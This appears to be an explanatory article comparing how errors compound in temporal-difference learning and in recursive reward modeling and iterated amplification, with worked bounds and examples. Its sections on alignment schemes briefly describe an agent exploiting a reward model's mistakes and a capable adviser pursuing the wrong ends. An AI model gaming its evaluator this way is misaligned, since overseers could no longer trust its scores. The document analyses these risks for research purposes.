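# How errors grow when evaluators are trained on evaluators: temporal-difference learning and recursive reward modeling

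## Two ways to train an evaluator on an evaluator's judgments

In machine learning, an evaluator is a learned model that scores things such as a position in a game, a robot's next movement, or a chatbot's answer. It is trained to match targets, which are numbers or labels. The most trustworthy targets come from outside the training process, such as the final result of a game or the judgment of a person who has checked the work. But results often arrive late, and people cannot check everything, so researchers have built methods in which part of the target is the output of a learned evaluator. They call this bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name, which resamples a data set.

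Two families of methods train an evaluator on an evaluator's judgments. Temporal-difference learning, a central idea in reinforcement learning, trains a model's estimate of future reward toward the same model's later estimates. Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification, which groups at DeepMind and OpenAI proposed in late 2018, are meant for tasks that a person cannot judge unaided, so AI systems from earlier rounds of training help the person judge the systems of the next round. In either family, a mistake by one evaluator can become part of another's training target. What happens to the mistake after that depends a good deal on the anchor, the information that enters the loop from outside, such as a real reward, a final outcome or a human judgment.

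### Learning from the next estimate

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts step by step, following a rule for choosing actions, its policy. After each action the environment moves into a new state and yields a number, the reward. The return from step t onward adds up the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that comes two steps late counts for 0.81 if γ = 0.9, and for the full 1 if γ = 1. A value function gives the average return an agent would get by starting from a state and following a given policy.

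The agent does not start out with the true value function and has to form an estimate, V, from experience. Monte Carlo methods wait until an episode (one game, one trip) has ended, then move V(Sₜ) part of the way toward the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference methods need only the next step. The simplest of them, TD(0), makes the following update, as Sutton and Barto give it in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*:

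V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The target is Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), a real reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The quantity in brackets is the TD error, the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target. The step size α is the fraction of that gap that one update closes. The value error is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Much of the trouble with bootstrapping arises because an agent can observe TD errors but not value errors.

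Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a drive home, where the reward is elapsed minutes and there is no discounting. When the driver leaves the highway, she expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. She gets home 23 minutes after leaving the highway. A Monte Carlo update compares 15 with 23, an error of eight minutes, but only once she is home. TD(0) compares 15 with 10 + 10 while she is still behind the truck, a TD error of five. The two remaining legs of the trip add TD errors of three and zero, so the total is also eight. In general, if V stays fixed during an episode, the discounted TD errors from any state onward sum exactly to the gap between the return and the estimate for that state.

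A smaller example, a chain of three states A → B → C → end, shows how information about the reward spreads between states. The last transition gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. With γ = 1, the true value of each state is 1, since the agent always reaches the reward. The agent's value estimates all start at 0, and α = 0.5. It updates the estimate for each state as it leaves that state, starting with A.

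| After episode | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first episode, only C's estimate changes, because only C is next to the real reward. In the second, B moves halfway toward C's estimate of 0.5, and in the third, A moves halfway toward B's estimate of 0.25. Information about the reward moves back one state per episode, and A and B each learn from a neighbor whose own estimate is still wrong. During the second episode, the TD error at A is 0 while its value error is 1, so someone who monitored only TD errors at A would not detect the value error.

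On this chain Monte Carlo does better, since it would put all three states at 0.875 after three episodes. Bootstrapping helps when the agent already knows part of the problem. In an example from Sutton and Barto, the driver's office moves to a new building with a new parking lot, but she still enters the highway at the same place. Her estimates from the highway onward rest on years of trips. A TD update immediately uses them to improve the estimate for the new lot, whereas Monte Carlo would learn that estimate from the total time of each new trip, including any delays behind trucks. A TD update would pass on a bad estimate of the highway just as quickly.

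For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, TD(0) converges to the true values if the agent keeps visiting every state and the step size shrinks suitably. Some proofs extend to linear approximations, but there are fewer guarantees beyond that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings among the field's practical weaknesses. The estimates can grow without bound when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training (learning about one policy from data produced by another) are combined. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

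### When the reward has to come from a judge

TD learning takes a reward as given, such as a game's score or a trip's duration. An email, a business plan or a piece of software has no such built-in reward, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning one from people. A user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, for instance by saying which of two attempts is better. A reward model learns to predict those judgments and scores the agent far more often than the user could. The agent trains on these scores by reinforcement learning. The agent and the reward model train at the same time so that the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a way to exploit it.

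In this arrangement, the user judges outcomes, and the agent has to work out which of its actions led to a good one. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They note that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because with only two possible answers, judging an answer can be as hard as finding it. They expect evaluation to be easier again when the user also asks for an explanation.

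An agent of this kind may also contain a value function and train it by TD learning. The "real reward" in the TD target is then a reward model's output, so one bootstrapped loop sits inside another. Distinguishing the two loops matters when tracing an error to its source, because the value function can converge perfectly to the expected sum of the reward model's scores even if those scores are wrong.

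Plain reward modeling stops working where the user cannot judge the outcome. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, corporate networks, and new genes whose effects on an ecosystem take years to show. They propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained by reward modeling help the user judge later agents. In step 1, the user trains an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modeling on a task that the user can judge alone. In step k, the user trains agent Aₖ, and agent Aₖ₋₁ helps with the judging. Agent Aₖ₋₁ may summarize long material, supply background facts, interpret Aₖ's internals, or solve a sub-problem that the user has separated from the task. The user's assisted judgments train a reward model, which then trains Aₖ.

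Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, a user would have to read every draft in full, which takes a lot of time and effort. So the user first trains assistants to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text than the book does. Most educated people could do them, or at least judge whether an assistant had done them well. The user then relies on the assistants' reports to rate the novel.

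So the assistants' task differs from the novelist's. Aₖ₋₁ learns to help evaluate Aₖ's work, and the scheme can progress to harder tasks only if giving that help is a simpler and narrower task than doing the work. The help also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the ending follows from the plot, for example, training doesn't reward the novelist agent for getting endings right, and the agent may optimize them in some arbitrary direction. As k rises, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more details to systems that proved reliable in earlier rounds. Leike and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to train all the agents jointly, so that each learns on the inputs it will actually receive.

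### Amplify, then distill

A month earlier, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had described a more general loop involving a human expert, H, and a model, X, that learns to answer questions. H gets a question too hard to answer alone, breaks it into subquestions, sends each one to a copy of X, and composes an answer from the replies. Christiano and colleagues call this combination of H and several copies of X Amplifyᴴ(X). X then trains to reproduce the combination's answers in a single pass, a step usually called distillation. The improved X makes the next combination stronger, and the loop repeats.

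One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Real data on which design served a city better takes ten years to arrive. This is an extreme case of the difficulty with Monte Carlo methods, because the outcome comes too late to learn from. Under amplification, the person asks copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. Each of those questions can be split further, into questions about maintenance costs, waiting times or disruption from construction. Combining the replies takes value judgments, and X is supposed to learn these from the person along with the facts.

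In Christiano and colleagues' implementation four processes run in parallel:

1. The person answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict the person's decisions from those records.
3. H′ takes the person's place and, again with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X trains by supervised learning on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

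H′ saves a great deal of human labor, but it is also a second place where a learned model's errors can enter the targets. H′ has to predict how a person would react to X's replies, which change as X improves, so it needs continual retraining.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person. But the person can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones by splitting them up, and X learns those answers too. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target that stays modestly ahead of it. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their combined answers still provide a useful training signal. In the paper's experiments on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded program in the person's role, X learned almost as quickly as it did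 when trained on the true answers.

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of this loop. The user and Aₖ₋₁ form the amplified system, which produces evaluations instead of answers. In distillation, a reward model first learns to predict those evaluations, and Aₖ then learns to earn high scores from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already expected to use this variant for many important applications, learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximize it. Replacing imitation with reward maximization changes how errors behave. A model that imitates answers more or less reproduces their mistakes, whereas one that maximizes a score searches for outputs that score well, including some that do so only because the reward model is wrong about them.

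### The link to the Bellman update

Christiano and colleagues draw the comparison between the two families. They call their method very similar to expert iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. In expert iteration, a neural network guides a search through possible moves, and the search plays better than the network would alone. The network is then trained to match the search, and the improved network guides a better search. Christiano and colleagues also call expert iteration closely analogous to the Bellman update in Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that scores actions instead of states. The update moves an action's score toward the reward it brings plus the discounted score of the best next action, which amounts to a one-step search. They regard all of these methods as analogs of dynamic programming (solving a problem from the solutions of its subproblems)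 with neural networks in place of lookup tables.

Written side by side, the two updates do look alike:

V(S) moves toward R + γV(S′)

X(Q) moves toward the answer of Amplifyᴴ(X) to Q

In both lines, the model being trained also appears on the right-hand side, but the second line contains no R. Christiano and colleagues call this absence the key difference between their method and expert iteration. A game's rules determine who has won, while in amplification the objective exists only in how a person splits questions and combines replies. They discuss the analogy in a few sentences and derive no error bound from it.

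Christiano had already compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out a limit of the comparison. People usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without asking separately whether it is capable and whether it pursues the right goal. An adviser on transit policy could be very good at producing persuasive answers and still serve the wrong ends, and no measure like a win rate would reveal this.

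The absence of R also means that amplification can converge to bad answers. For a fixed policy and γ below 1, the true value function is the only solution to the Bellman equation, so a table-based TD learner trained on real rewards has the right values once it converges. Amplification also has a fixed point. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) explains that a model trained to imitate its own amplified version tends, in the limit, toward what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an immense tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. Reaching it would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Even a loop that matched HCH exactly could give bad answers because, as Hubinger notes, the people in the tree might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

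The table sets out this contrast and three others that follow from the definitions of the methods.

| | Temporal-difference learning | Recursive reward modeling | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supplies the target | The observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state | The user's judgment, with help from agent Aₖ₋₁ | The answer that a person, or a model of that person, composes from X's replies |
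| Where the anchor enters | At every step, through the reward; at the end of an episode, where the value is 0 by definition | In every round, through the user; without AI help only in step 1 | Through the person's choice of subquestions and way of combining replies; most directly on questions the person can answer alone |
| Whether the task changes | No: one policy, one value function | Yes: each agent's task is harder and broader than the last | The range of questions can stay fixed, but X masters harder ones over time |
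| Whether a correct answer exists independently of training | Yes: the expected return | In principle, in the user's intentions; nobody can read it off directly once the user needs help | Not as an outside standard: the person's way of splitting and combining defines the goal |

The difference in the last row makes recursive schemes difficult to audit. Anyone who doubts a TD learner's estimate can run more episodes to the end and average the returns, but checking the evaluation of the tenth agent in a recursive scheme may itself require the ninth.

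Leike and colleagues hope for an argument by induction. The first agent is sound because a person judged it directly. If a sound agent always helps to produce a sound successor, then every agent in the hierarchy is sound. In a critique of Christiano's proposal published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes an assumption close to the second premise. He thinks a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned, because parts that each carry out a fragment of an optimization procedure may not understand the procedure, so they cannot tell whether the whole serves good or evil. His target is a system that divides its thinking among many small workers. The objection applies less directly where a person judges the final outcome, although a person who depends on more assistance sees less of that outcome first-hand.

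Leike and colleagues say the induction works only if someone can bound the accumulation of errors, and they leave open whether anyone can. Mistakes by the narrower agent Aₖ₋₁ might lead to larger mistakes in the training of Aₖ. Or it might be possible to make the training self-correcting, so that small mistakes shrink, for example by using ensembles of agents or agents trained specifically to find and counteract the errors of others.

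## Calculating how an error grows over repeated steps

Leike and colleagues' argument by induction works only if errors stay small from one round to the next. Two numbers go a long way toward settling whether they do. The per-step error, ε, is the new error that one round of training adds. The error multiplier, L, is the factor by which a round enlarges or shrinks the error it inherits. If e(k) is the error after k rounds, then

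e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

The relation is an inequality because old and new errors sometimes cancel. Applying it k times gives

e(k) ≤ Lᵏ·e(0) + ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the sum of the new errors, each multiplied by L once for every round since it entered. If L is below 1, old errors shrink and the second term never exceeds ε/(1−L). If L is 1, they don't shrink, and the bound rises by ε every round. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.1 and no initial error.

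| L | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.59 | 5.73 | 116 | none |

After five rounds, the rows for L = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are still close together, so it would be hard to tell from a short trial which of them a loop resembles. L has a similar effect on an error already present at the start. After 20 rounds, an initial error of size 10 shrinks to 1.2 at L = 0.9 and grows to 67 at L = 1.1. Halving ε halves every entry in the table, but at L = 1.1 the bound returns to its previous size after only about seven more rounds.

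### The multiplier in temporal-difference learning

For TD methods, L is the discount factor γ, and the proof takes a few lines. With a fixed policy, the Bellman operator, T, replaces the estimate for each state by the average one-step target:

(TV)(s) = average of [R + γV(S′)] over what can happen next from s

Take two estimates, V and W, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. Both targets contain the same rewards, which cancel on subtraction:

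(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) = γ × average of [V(S′) − W(S′)]

No gap inside that average is larger than d, so after the update the two estimates differ by at most γd at every state. Mathematicians call an operator with this property a contraction. If W is the true value function, which T leaves unchanged, then each application of T shrinks the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size. As Scherrer (2007) notes in *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration*, the version of T that takes the best action in each state is also a contraction with factor γ. The same argument works because the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries.

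On a large problem nobody can apply T exactly. Approximate value iteration computes TV plus an error of at most ε at any state. Scherrer's examples of where this error comes from include rounding, a model that cannot represent the result, and estimated transition probabilities. The largest value error then obeys e(k+1) ≤ γe(k) + ε, and in the long run it is at most

ε/(1−γ)

With ε = 0.1, this is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. If the rewards come from a reward model whose scores can be off by 0.1 at every step, those errors alone can produce value errors this large. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) uses the same recursion for games between agents and for problems with uncertain dynamics. The multiplier is again γ, but each round adds a new error of 2(1+γ)δ, where δ is the error in the operator. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that paper's measure of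 error can settle as high as 3.8.

The same sum lets an agent use the Bellman error, which it can measure, to bound the error in V, which it can't. The Bellman error at a state is the TD error averaged over everything that can happen next, and its size is how far T would move the estimate there. Suppose T moves no entry of V by more than ε. A second application moves each entry by at most γε, a third by at most γ²ε, and so on. Repeated applications converge to the true values, so no entry of V is further from its true value than ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). *Max-Plus Matching Pursuit for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) contains a similar proof.

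This is a weak guarantee when γ is close to 1. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that if the largest Bellman error is C, the largest value error lies between C/(1+γ) and C/(1−γ). For C = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.05 to 10. The value error reaches the upper limit when the estimate is wrong by the same amount everywhere. If every estimate is 10 too high, the targets are 9.9 too high, so the gap between estimate and target is only 0.1.

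A real TD learner learns from one sampled transition at a time, so its targets are also noisy. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, survey how such noise affects a contraction. With a constant step size, the mean squared error falls geometrically to a floor proportional to the step size. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the error goes to zero. Averaging removes random noise, so it is less of a problem than a persistent error of the same size.

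Sampling slows the contraction, however. In table-based Q-learning, each update changes a single entry. Chen and Maguluri give the multiplier of the average update as 1 − D(1−γ), where D is the share of updates that goes to the least-visited state-action pair. With 100 pairs visited equally often and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.999 instead of 0.9, and a small step size brings it even closer to 1.

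### From wrong values to wrong actions

Agents use value estimates to choose actions, so a designer may care more about lost reward than about the estimates themselves. Suppose no estimate is off by more than δ, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. In one choice it may overrate the result of a poor action by δ and underrate the result of a good one by δ. Both results lie one step ahead, so the choice can cost up to 2γδ. The agent chooses again at every later step, and the discounted costs add up to at most 2γδ/(1−γ). Setting δ = ε/(1−γ) gives a bound that Scherrer credits to a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis:

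lost reward ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 1,980 at γ = 0.99. Neither figure is useful if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound falls below these limits only when ε is less than about 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

The bound is this loose because it combines worst cases that rarely occur together. To reach it, new errors would have to be as large as possible in every round and point in the most harmful direction at the states where the agent makes its choices. The uniform error that maximizes the value error doesn't affect those choices, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Scherrer therefore states his bounds in terms of the span of an error, its largest value minus its smallest, which is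 zero for a uniform shift.

The bound is also loose because ε is the largest error at any state, while training usually reduces an average error. Scherrer describes bounds by Rémi Munos that use an average error instead. These bounds include a coefficient that measures how strongly the agent's transitions can concentrate on states that had little weight in the average. If the average weights all states equally, this coefficient lies between 1 and the number of states.

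If the estimates converge and the remaining Bellman error is 0.1, the bounds lose one factor of 1/(1−γ) and fall from 18 and 1,980 to 1.8 and 19.8. Stopping early also limits the total error, because errors accumulate over rounds. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives the accumulated error after t rounds of approximate policy iteration as at most β(1−γᵗ)/(1−γ), where β is the largest error in any round. For β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.96 after ten rounds, about a tenth of its eventual limit.

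The formulas are more useful for showing how the bounds scale than for their absolute values. Doubling 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, doubles the bound on the value error and about quadruples the bound on lost reward. Methods that shorten the chain of backups reduce the multiplier. According to Chen and Maguluri, how much bootstrapping helps or hurts efficiency overall is still an open problem, because upper bounds like these cannot determine this without matching lower bounds.

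### When the model cannot represent the true values

So far ε has covered every kind of new error. A model with fewer adjustable numbers than there are states cannot match all its targets at once, so it makes an error that no amount of data removes. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) works out how much error this limitation causes in linear models, which estimate a value as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state.

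The proof above breaks down here, since fitting the features to a target can increase the largest error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead measure error as a root mean square in which each state counts according to how often the policy visits it. By this measure T still contracts with factor γ, and fitting the features never moves two estimates further apart, so the two steps together are a contraction. The argument requires the training data to come from following the policy itself. For TD(0), the bound they obtain is

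error of TD's final estimate ≤ 1/(1−γ) × error of the best estimate the features allow

A footnote in the journal paper gives a smaller factor, which *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) states explicitly as 1/√(1−γ²). This is 2.3 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 7.1 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, also gives the bound for targets that extend further ahead before bootstrapping. The factor in that bound falls to 1 when there is no bootstrapping.

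If the features can represent the true values, the right-hand side is zero and TD finds them. Otherwise TD can settle on an estimate worse than the model's best, because bootstrapping puts the model's unavoidable error into the targets. Consider an agent that moves at random between two states and earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, both states have a true value of 10. The model has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The best fit is w = 6, which gives estimates of 6 and 12 and a root mean square error of 3.2. TD(0) settles at about w = 3.2, which gives estimates of 3.2 and 6.3 and an error of 5.5. With γ = 0.99, the true values are both 100 and the best fit gives 60 and 120, but TD(0) settles at 5.5 and 11.

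*Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020) shows that for linear models, no method using the same kind of data can guarantee a better worst-case factor, which becomes 1/(1−γ²) for squared errors. On many particular problems, the best achievable factor is much smaller. The penalty also disappears when there are far more samples than states, because one can then estimate the rewards and transitions directly, solve for the values and then fit the features to them, but people mostly use function approximation when they have far fewer samples than that.

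### When an answer depends on several others

The Bellman operator contracts because it averages over next states and then discounts the result. The contraction is weaker if an action produces several successors whose values are added together. *TreeDQN* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning for combinatorial optimization, shows that the operator still contracts if the expected number of successors stays below 1/γ even in the worst case. At γ = 0.9, that limit is about 1.11 successors. Each step in effect multiplies the error by γ times the expected number of successors. According to the paper, this result does not guarantee convergence for neural networks.

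Amplification branches by design, and nothing in it plays the role of a discount. Elementary probability is enough to estimate how its errors grow. Suppose an answer is right only if all b of its subanswers are right, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. All of them are right with probability (1−ε)ᵇ, so the answer is wrong with probability

1 − (1−ε)ᵇ

For ε = 1% this is 2.97% with three subanswers and 9.6% with ten. When ε is small, the probability is close to bε. It never exceeds bε, even if the mistakes are related, because the chance that at least one of several mistakes occurs is at most the sum of their individual chances. Related mistakes help in this case. If all the copies of the model fail on the same occasions, the answer is wrong only ε of the time.

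Over several levels the effect compounds. Call questions that the person can answer alone level 0, and let a question at each higher level depend on b answers from the level below. Let composing an answer and distilling it into the model add a further error probability of ε. If p(j) is the chance of a wrong answer at level j, then

p(j+1) = 1 − (1−ε)(1−p(j))ᵇ ≤ b·p(j) + ε

This is the recursion from the start of the section with L = b. The table uses b = 3.

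| Level | Answers that must all be right | Wrong if ε = 1% | Wrong if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 13 | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 40 | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 121 | 70.4% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 364 | 97.4% | 30.5% |

Making every step ten times as reliable allows about two more levels. The error depends on the depth of the questions, not the number of training rounds. Under these assumptions, a model that has learned to answer level 3 questions has an error of about 33% however long it trains on them, and the error rises when it moves on to level 4. In recursive reward modeling, depth and the number of rounds increase together.

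*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies language models that call themselves on subtasks and receive only the answers back. One example combines a prover and a verifier. When a proof is incomplete, the verifier sends the remaining subgoals to the prover and accepts the proof only if all of them succeed, so one subgoal that wrongly fails is enough to reject a valid proof. The prover gets several attempts and needs only one to pass. More attempts make the system less likely to miss a valid proof but more likely to accept a bad one. If the verifier accepts a bad proof 1% of the time, it will accept at least one of five independent bad attempts 4.9% of the time. A single error rate would not show this difference between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.

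In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to decide positions in Go on a 4×4 board by reproducing the search of an exact solver. The model reproduced the whole search correctly on 91.8% of new positions like those in training, but on only 38.5% of positions that needed longer searches than any in training. The calculation predicts a drop because longer searches offer more opportunities for a mistake, but these searches were also unfamiliar to the model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Recursion itself did not cause the drop, since two comparison models that kept the search in a single running context reproduced only 1.0% and 5.6% of the longer searches correctly.

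Final answers were correct more often than the searches behind them. On the familiar kind of position, the comparison model that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning named the right result 96.9% of the time, but did so through a valid search only 81.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts and to faulty searches that happened to end on the right answer. The all-must-be-right formula underestimates the accuracy of final answers because a wrong step does not always change the outcome.

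### Ways of combining answers that absorb mistakes

How the person combines the subanswers can matter more than how many there are. A verdict that a program has no security hole may well be wrong if a single check was wrong. A rating of a novel that averages reports on plot, characters and prose is less sensitive to a single error. If no report is off by more than one point, the average isn't either, so L is at most 1. If the errors are independent and have no common bias, an average of four reports will typically have half the error of a single report. By contrast, if the person adds up five cost estimates, each off by as much as $2 million, the total can be off by $10 million, so L is 5.

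A yes-or-no verdict can also be right when some of its subanswers are wrong. Suppose a verdict depends on three subanswers, and any two correct ones are enough to get it right. If each is wrong independently with probability p, the verdict is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a 10% error rate falls to 2.8%. If each level adds an error of 1%, as in the first of the table's two cases, the total settles at about 1.03% instead of climbing to 97.4% by level 5. The same arithmetic applies to voting among copies of a model. It lowers the error rate only when p is below one half (60% becomes 65%), and it doesn't help when all three make the same mistake.

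A recursive scheme has no single multiplier. It may be b, 1, or well below 1, depending on the question and on what the person does with the replies. These multipliers can't be compared numerically with γ, because they apply to different kinds of error. In the TD bounds, e is a distance from a true value, in units of reward, while in the branching calculation it is the probability of a wrong verdict. Neither measures how much the errors matter, since a value estimate can be wrong at every state and still rank all the actions correctly, and a judge that errs once in a thousand cases may err on the most important one. An agent that maximizes a judge's score also seeks out the judge's mistakes, so an error rate measured on ordinary outputs can be much too low for the outputs the agent eventually produces.

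### Looking for a contraction in recursive reward modeling

Nobody appears to have published a general contraction result for recursive reward modeling, and the method's structure gives reason to doubt that one exists. The Bellman proof compares two estimates on the same states before and after the same operation. In recursive reward modeling, the task changes with every agent, so each round multiplies the inherited error by its own factor, and the total change is the product of those factors. If two rounds each shrink an error to 80% of its size and a third triples it, the error ends up at 1.92 times its original size.

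The nearest result concerns a simpler loop, in which a language model scores its own answers and trains on the scores. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, take the reward for an answer to be the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. They then track κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.1 on every question has κ = 10, and complete confidence means κ = 1. After T rounds,

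κ(T) ≤ U + qᵀ(κ(0) − U)

where q is below 1 and U is the level at which κ settles. The effect of the starting point fades geometrically, as in any contraction. With more samples per round q is smaller, so the fading is faster. The result rests on several assumptions, among them that the model's confidence in its top answer never falls below some positive minimum in any round.

The effect of low initial confidence is what contracts here. A model that is certain of a wrong answer has κ = 1, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit any external preference, and the loop they analyze has no anchor. Their theorem explains how such training can become stable, but it does not limit how far the model's judgments can be from a person's.

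Without a theorem, someone who runs a recursive scheme can still estimate a multiplier from data, for instance by adding a known error in one round and measuring how much of it reaches the next. *S-AI-Recursive* (2026), a paper on repeated reasoning steps, shows how to report such a number honestly. For a shortest-path task, it proves that the contraction factor is γ. For Sudoku, it proves only that the process reaches a stable point, and it separately lists a contraction factor of about 0.95, the median measured along actual runs. A multiplier of 0.95 at every step would keep the accumulated error below 20ε, but a median of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that limit, because half of the measured factors could be higher, and some could be above 1.

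## Checking whether the estimates can diverge: the deadly triad

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's guarantee for linear models requires training data that come from following the policy. If the data come from elsewhere, TD estimates can grow without limit, even when every true value is zero. The cause is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, known as the deadly triad. Hanna points out in the lecture slides *Off-Policy Function Approximation* that with function approximation, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

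### Two states and one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0, and w = 0 is correct. Training starts at w = 10, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, and updates only state 1.

The estimates begin at 10 and 20. The target for state 1 is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so the TD error is 9.8 and the update raises w to 10.98. This also raises the estimate for state 2 to 21.96. The next target is therefore 21.74, and the TD error has grown to 10.76. In general the TD error is (2γ−1)w, and each update gives

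w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

With these numbers, every update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w has grown about 11,500-fold, to roughly 115,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't stop it, because when γ is above 0.5, the factor is above 1 for any positive α.

If we also update state 2, and leaving it ends the episode, its target is 0 and its TD error is −2w. The estimate for state 2 changes twice as much as w does, so the update multiplies the error by 2 as well as by α, giving w ← (1−4α)w = 0.6w. One trip through both states multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6 ≈ 0.66. Ten trips reduce it from 10 to 0.15.

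If state 2 leads back to itself forever, including it in training isn't always enough to prevent divergence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses this chain, also with γ = 0.99, and describes the correct answer as a repelling equilibrium for the off-policy update, meaning that any small error pushes the weight further away. An update at state 2 now compares 2w with a target of 1.98w, and shrinks w by only 0.4%. It takes 24 of these updates to undo one update at state 1. An agent that follows the policy makes enough of them, because it passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. A program that updates the two states equally often makes w grow by 9.4% with every pair of updates. Training therefore has to include state 2 about as often as the policy would visit it.

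The growth also stops if the learner gives up either of the other two parts:

- Without bootstrapping, the target for state 1 is the return that actually followed, which is 0. Each update multiplies w by 0.9, even if state 2 never gets an update. Zhang and Stone, in the course slides *Off-policy Methods with Approximation*, give the reason: Monte Carlo targets contain only real rewards, which limits the error.
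- Without function approximation, each state has its own entry in a table. If training still updates only state 1, its estimate rises from 10 to 19.8 and stops there. That is a worse estimate than the original one, but it no longer raises its own target.

Rawat uses the triad to explain an early success, the backgammon program TD-Gammon. It combined bootstrapping with a neural network, but it trained on-policy, learning from games played by the same policy whose values it was estimating. On-policy training helps explain the success but didn't guarantee convergence, since the convergence proofs cover tables and linear models, not neural networks.

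### The condition that on-policy data satisfy

For a linear model, the average TD update has the form

w ← w + α(b − Aw)

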